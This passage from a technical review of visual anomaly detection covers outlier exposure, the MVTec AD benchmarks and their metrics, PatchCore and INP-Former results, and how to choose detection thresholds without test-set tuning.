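Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels*, note that the setting where normal images come from many classes but have no class labels had received little attention. One possible use is finding new kinds of star among images of known ones. Their method clusters the normal images, fine-tunes a pretrained network to predict the clusters in place of class labels, and scores each new image by its distance to the nearest training image.

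Labels may matter less than expected. Tack and colleagues trained CSI on all of CIFAR-10 without labels and tested it with CIFAR-100 as the outliers, getting an AUROC of 89.2%. A version of CSI that used the labels got 90.5%, and an ordinary classifier trained with labels got 85.8% using the softmax score.

### A few random photographs are enough

Anomaly-detection researchers usually avoid training on anomalies because they believe no sample could cover everything that might go wrong. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen et al., 2021) tested this belief by training an ordinary two-class classifier to separate the normal images from random photographs, a simple form of outlier exposure. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff et al., 2022) extended the experiments and compared the classifier with CSI.

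They also tested a hypersphere classifier, which uses the same outliers but, like Deep SVDD, gathers normal images around a point. It sets the probability that an image is normal to exp(−‖φ(x)‖²), so only images near the origin of feature space can count as normal.

| Detector | Random outliers in training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | No | 64.8% | 61.1% |
| CSI | No | 94.3% | 91.6% |
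| Hypersphere classifier | Yes | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Ordinary classifier | Yes | 96.1% | 97.7% |

The ordinary classifier did best, and it needed very few outliers. On ImageNet-30, Ruff and colleagues used 64 random photographs as outliers to beat the previous record of 85.7%, and Liznerski and colleagues used about 256 to beat CSI's 91.6%. The hypersphere classifier was better only with fewer than about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 or 32 on ImageNet-30.

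The ImageNet-30 result is more convincing than the CIFAR-10 result. Its outliers were random photographs from the full ImageNet database with the ImageNet-1K classes removed, and those classes include all 30 test classes. The CIFAR-10 outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which probably contains other pictures of the test classes.

Liznerski and colleagues reached 79.3% AUROC on ten ImageNet classes with a single outlier image per class. But they found those images by searching for the highest AUROC on the test set, so a user could not have picked them in advance. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of detector scored 77.7% with the best single outliers and 43.3% with the worst.

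Ruff and colleagues suggest that one photograph is so useful for training because it contains informative features at many scales, from fine texture to overall shape. When they blurred the 64 outliers, the AUROC fell quickly. This fits their explanation, but the classifier may instead have learned to recognise the blur, as Hendrycks and colleagues' classifier learned to recognise added noise.

Random photographs stop being useful when the anomalies are subtle. On MVTec AD, a benchmark of manufacturing defects, Liznerski and colleagues' ordinary classifier scored 66% and the hypersphere classifier about 70%, compared with about 99% for PatchCore, a leading defect detector. Adding more photographs made almost no difference. A network can separate screws from pictures of cats by learning what a screw looks like, but a screw with a damaged thread still looks like a screw. Ruff and colleagues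 had already suggested moving to harder tests such as MVTec AD.

### MVTec AD

MVTec, a machine-vision software company, published MVTec AD in 2019. The dataset has 5,354 images in 15 categories. Five are textures (carpet, grid, leather, tile and wood) and ten are objects, such as bottles, screws, pills and zippers. According to *A Review of Benchmarks for Visual Defect Detection in the Manufacturing Industry* (2023), the images range from 700 to 1,024 pixels on each side.

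All 3,629 training images show flawless items. *MIAD* (2022), which introduces a similar dataset, reports 467 flawless and 1,258 defective images in the test set, with 73 types of defect, including scratches, cracks, contamination and broken parts. Each defective image has a mask marking the defective pixels.

Researchers originally trained a separate detector for each category. Many now train a single detector for all 15, which is harder because it must not confuse what is normal for a carpet with what is normal for a pill. Either way, they average the results over the categories.

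### Scoring images, pixels and regions

A defect detector usually produces an anomaly map, which gives every pixel or small patch its own score. Researchers evaluate the map in several ways.

Image-level AUROC measures how well a detector's scores separate defective images from flawless ones. Each image needs a single score, such as the highest value in its anomaly map or the average of the highest 1% of values. The metric doesn't measure whether the detector located the defect, so a detector that ranked every defective image above the flawless ones because of a reflection in the corner would still get a perfect score.

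Pixel-level AUROC treats every pixel as a separate test case, with defective pixels as the positive class. Per-region overlap (PRO) gives each defect equal weight regardless of its size. At a given threshold, with R defects in the test set,

PRO = (1/R) · Σ_r (flagged pixels in defect r) / (all pixels in defect r)

Researchers plot PRO against the share of good pixels that the detector wrongly flags. AU-PRO is the area under this curve up to a limit on that share, usually 30%, divided by the limit so that the maximum is 100%.

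Two examples with images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels show how the metrics can disagree. In case A, the only defect is a pinhole of 100 pixels. The detector gives all 100 the same fairly high score, but it scores 10,000 good pixels along a shiny edge even higher. In case B, the image has the pinhole and a stain of 9,900 pixels. The detector finds the stain perfectly but scores the pinhole like the defect-free surface.

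| Metric | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel AUROC | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Pixel average precision | 1% | 99% |
| AU-PRO, limit 30% | 96.7% | 57.5% |
| AU-PRO, limit 5% | 80.0% | 51.3% |

Pixel AUROC is almost perfect in both cases. In case A, the 10,000 false alarms cover 100 times the area of the defect but are only 1% of the good pixels. Average precision reflects this problem, but the missed pinhole in case B barely affects it because the stain has 99 times as many pixels. AU-PRO penalizes the missed pinhole, and lowering its limit makes it penalize false alarms more.

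The gap between pixel AUROC and average precision is large in real results too. In multi-class tests on MVTec AD, *A Comprehensive Library for Benchmarking Multi-class Visual Anomaly Detection* (2024) reports a pixel AUROC of 98.1% and an average precision of 57.1% for the detector InvAD, and 95.8% and 46.8% for CFLOW-AD. *Neural-Collapse-guided Task-Free Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports average precision alongside AUROC because of this gap.

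### How PatchCore nearly saturated the benchmark

PatchCore, from 2022, needs no training on the product images beyond storing examples:

1. It runs the flawless images through a network pretrained on ImageNet, and takes feature vectors from the middle layers for every small patch of each image.
2. It keeps a varied subset of these vectors, called the memory bank, and discards near-duplicates.
3. For a new image, it measures the distance from each patch's vector to the nearest one in the memory bank.
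4. The distances form the anomaly map, and the largest ones determine the score for the whole image.

Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score works in a similar way but uses one vector for the whole image, which a small scratch barely changes. A patch that contains the scratch, however, is unlike any patch of undamaged metal.

PatchCore's image-level AUROC of about 99% left little room for improvement. INP-Former, from 2025, summarises the normal-looking parts of each test image in a few vectors called prototypes, reconstructs the image's features from them, and flags whatever it reconstructs badly. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) retrained it as a single model for all 15 categories and got 99.7%, the same as the original result, with 100.0% on eight of the categories.

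At this level, the benchmark can barely distinguish useful design choices from useless ones. Liang and Osorio Rivera trained INP-Former with and without two extra loss terms, using five random seeds for each version. The four versions averaged between 99.60% and 99.64%, with standard deviations of up to 0.04 points.

High scores on MVTec AD also depend on its photographs showing aligned objects against plain backgrounds. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the backgrounds with random textures but kept the objects and defects. The scores of popular detectors fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points, and their ranking sometimes changed.

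### Harder successors

VisA, from 2022, has 12 object categories, many with complex structures, and 10,821 images. It is now close to saturated as well. INP-Former's image-level AUROC on VisA is 98.9%, both in the original paper and in Liang and Osorio Rivera's reproduction.

MVTec LOCO, also from 2022, contains 3,644 images in five categories. It tests detection of both ordinary damage, such as scratches and dents, and what MVTec calls logical anomalies, in which a required object is missing or a permitted object is in the wrong place. A detector that compares patches one at a time may miss logical anomalies because each patch can look normal on its own.

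Real-IAD (2024) is larger, with 30 categories. *SwinAD* (2026) describes it as having more variation within each category than MVTec AD and VisA, along with cluttered backgrounds, changes in lighting and viewpoint, and subtle defects.

Even a detector trained on a dataset as varied as Real-IAD needs examples of each new product. Liang and Osorio Rivera tested an INP-Former model trained on Real-IAD on the older benchmarks without further training. Its image-level AUROC was 69.2% on MVTec AD and 51.5% on VisA, where guessing would give 50%. After they trained about 5% of the model's parameters on flawless images from each benchmark, it reached 98.2% on MVTec AD and 94.4% on VisA.

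Scores dropped most on MVTec AD 2. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025), in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, designed it because the best methods on MVTec AD and VisA often differed by less than a percentage point of AU-PRO, a gap that could be due to chance. It has more than 8,000 images of eight products: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. Some are transparent, some overlap in heaps, and some have extremely small defects. None of the methods Heckler-Kram and colleagues tested reached an average AU-PRO of 60%.

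The test images come in three sets, one of which has public masks. For the other two, MVTec keeps the masks secret and scores submissions on its own server. The first secret set has the same lighting as the training images, and the second shows the same scenes under a mix of that lighting and new lighting.

INP-Former's image-level AUROC on the public set was 63.4%, more than 36 points lower than on MVTec AD. On wall plugs it was 46.1%, worse than guessing. Its pixel-level AUROC was still 88.0%, but its AU-PRO was 26.7% with the false-positive rate limited to 5%, as Heckler-Kram and colleagues recommend.

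The table gives results on the secret sets. F1 is the harmonic mean of pixel-level precision and recall at one chosen threshold. If a defect has 100 pixels and a detector flags 200 pixels, 80 of them in the defect, precision is 40%, recall is 80% and F1 is 53%.

| Detector | AU-PRO, limit 5%, familiar lighting | F1, familiar lighting | F1, mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 41.9% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
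| EfficientAD | 40.0% | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| INP-Former, default settings | 34.5% | – | – |
| SuperAD | – | 47.8% | 43.2% |
| ISVL | – | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD | – | 57.4% | 54.4% |

The AU-PRO column is not quite a fair comparison, because PatchCore and EfficientAD used larger input images than INP-Former. PatchCore's AU-PRO was only 28.8% with 256 by 256 pixel images, so image size alone can change how the methods rank.

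SuperAD and ISVL come from VAND 3.0, a 2025 competition described in *From Benchmarks to Reality* (2025). *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) presents an entry in the following year's competition. The method builds on PatchCore with a much larger pretrained network, and it randomly brightens and darkens the training images to prepare for new lighting. The defects it struggles to detect include missing parts, such as an empty vial, which resemble the logical anomalies in MVTec LOCO.

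### Who chooses the threshold?

PatchCore had a slightly higher AU-PRO than EfficientAD, but its F1 was about a quarter of EfficientAD's. AU-PRO covers many thresholds while F1 is measured at one, so a badly placed threshold is a likely reason for PatchCore's low F1. SuperAD, which uses a memory bank like PatchCore, had an F1 of 47.8%, though its features are also better.

Roming and colleagues point out that SuperAD's designers chose the threshold for each product that gave the highest F1 on test images with known defects. A factory that is just starting to make a product has no such images. Roming and colleagues instead held out an eighth of the flawless training images, found the score that 95% of the patches in those images stay below, and multiplied it by a constant to get the threshold.

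They report that constants between 1.3 and 1.5 worked well in their experiments. Since they ran their local tests on the public set, they probably used its defects to judge what worked. But one constant shared by all eight products leaves much less room for tuning than a separate threshold for each. The 2026 competition also required entrants to use the same design and settings for every product, because many of the best entries in 2025 had not done so.

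Setting the threshold can also be hard, even with a high AUROC on MVTec AD. Liang and Osorio Rivera set the threshold two standard deviations above the average score of the flawless test images. Of the 250 images with the smallest defects, only 63.6% scored above it. They pooled all 15 categories for this count, so separate thresholds for each product might have caught more.

Other settings raise the same difficulty. Cohen and colleagues found that their network detected anomalies best at a particular point in training, which was hard to identify without anomalies to test on. They averaged the network's weights over the course of training to avoid having to choose a point. Tack and colleagues chose CSI's rotations using only normal images, by checking which alteration a simpler network could most easily detect.

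A setting that works on one benchmark may also be wrong for the next. INP-Former uses six prototypes by default, and Liang and Osorio Rivera confirmed that this is reasonable for MVTec AD and VisA. On MVTec AD 2's public set, a single prototype was better. They then submitted both versions to the server, and the single prototype was also better on the secret sets. Under familiar lighting, its AU-PRO was 37.1%, compared with 34.5% for six prototypes. They trained each version only once, but they could not have fitted the choice to those test defects because the masks are secret.

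The server limits each team's number of submissions, which also makes it harder to tune on the secret sets. The protection is incomplete because the images are public. Roming and colleagues, for example, could see that the secret wall plugs had subtler defects than the public ones.

### Are pretrained features fair?

The overlap between pretraining data and test outliers also affects one-class CIFAR-10. Liznerski and colleagues list a mean AUROC of 92.5% for DN2, a detector that measures distances between features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. That network was trained to recognise dogs, ships and trucks, which are also CIFAR-10 classes.

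CLIP scored 98.5% on CIFAR-10 without any training on that dataset. Liznerski and colleagues gave it two descriptions, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of something", and used the softmax probability of the second as the OOD score. This method gives the detector the name of the normal class, which the original protocol does not provide. On MNIST, the same method scored only 59.0%.

Liznerski and colleagues question whether such comparisons are sound. They are partly reassured because CLIP's developers found that removing overlapping data barely changed performance on average, but that test measured classification, not anomaly detection. On ImageNet-30, Liznerski and colleagues left out detectors pretrained on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues used CLIP there because ImageNet pretraining includes the exact labels of the test classes. CLIP's pretraining doesn't use those labels, but its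 training images probably show all 30 classes.

The objection is weaker for defects. An ImageNet network may have learned what a screw is, but no ImageNet label separates good screws from damaged ones. General pretraining also doesn't guarantee that the features capture a tiny flaw. SuperADD uses a pretrained network with about 840 million parameters, yet its F1 was zero on MVTec AD 2's public images of cans, where people can barely see the defects.
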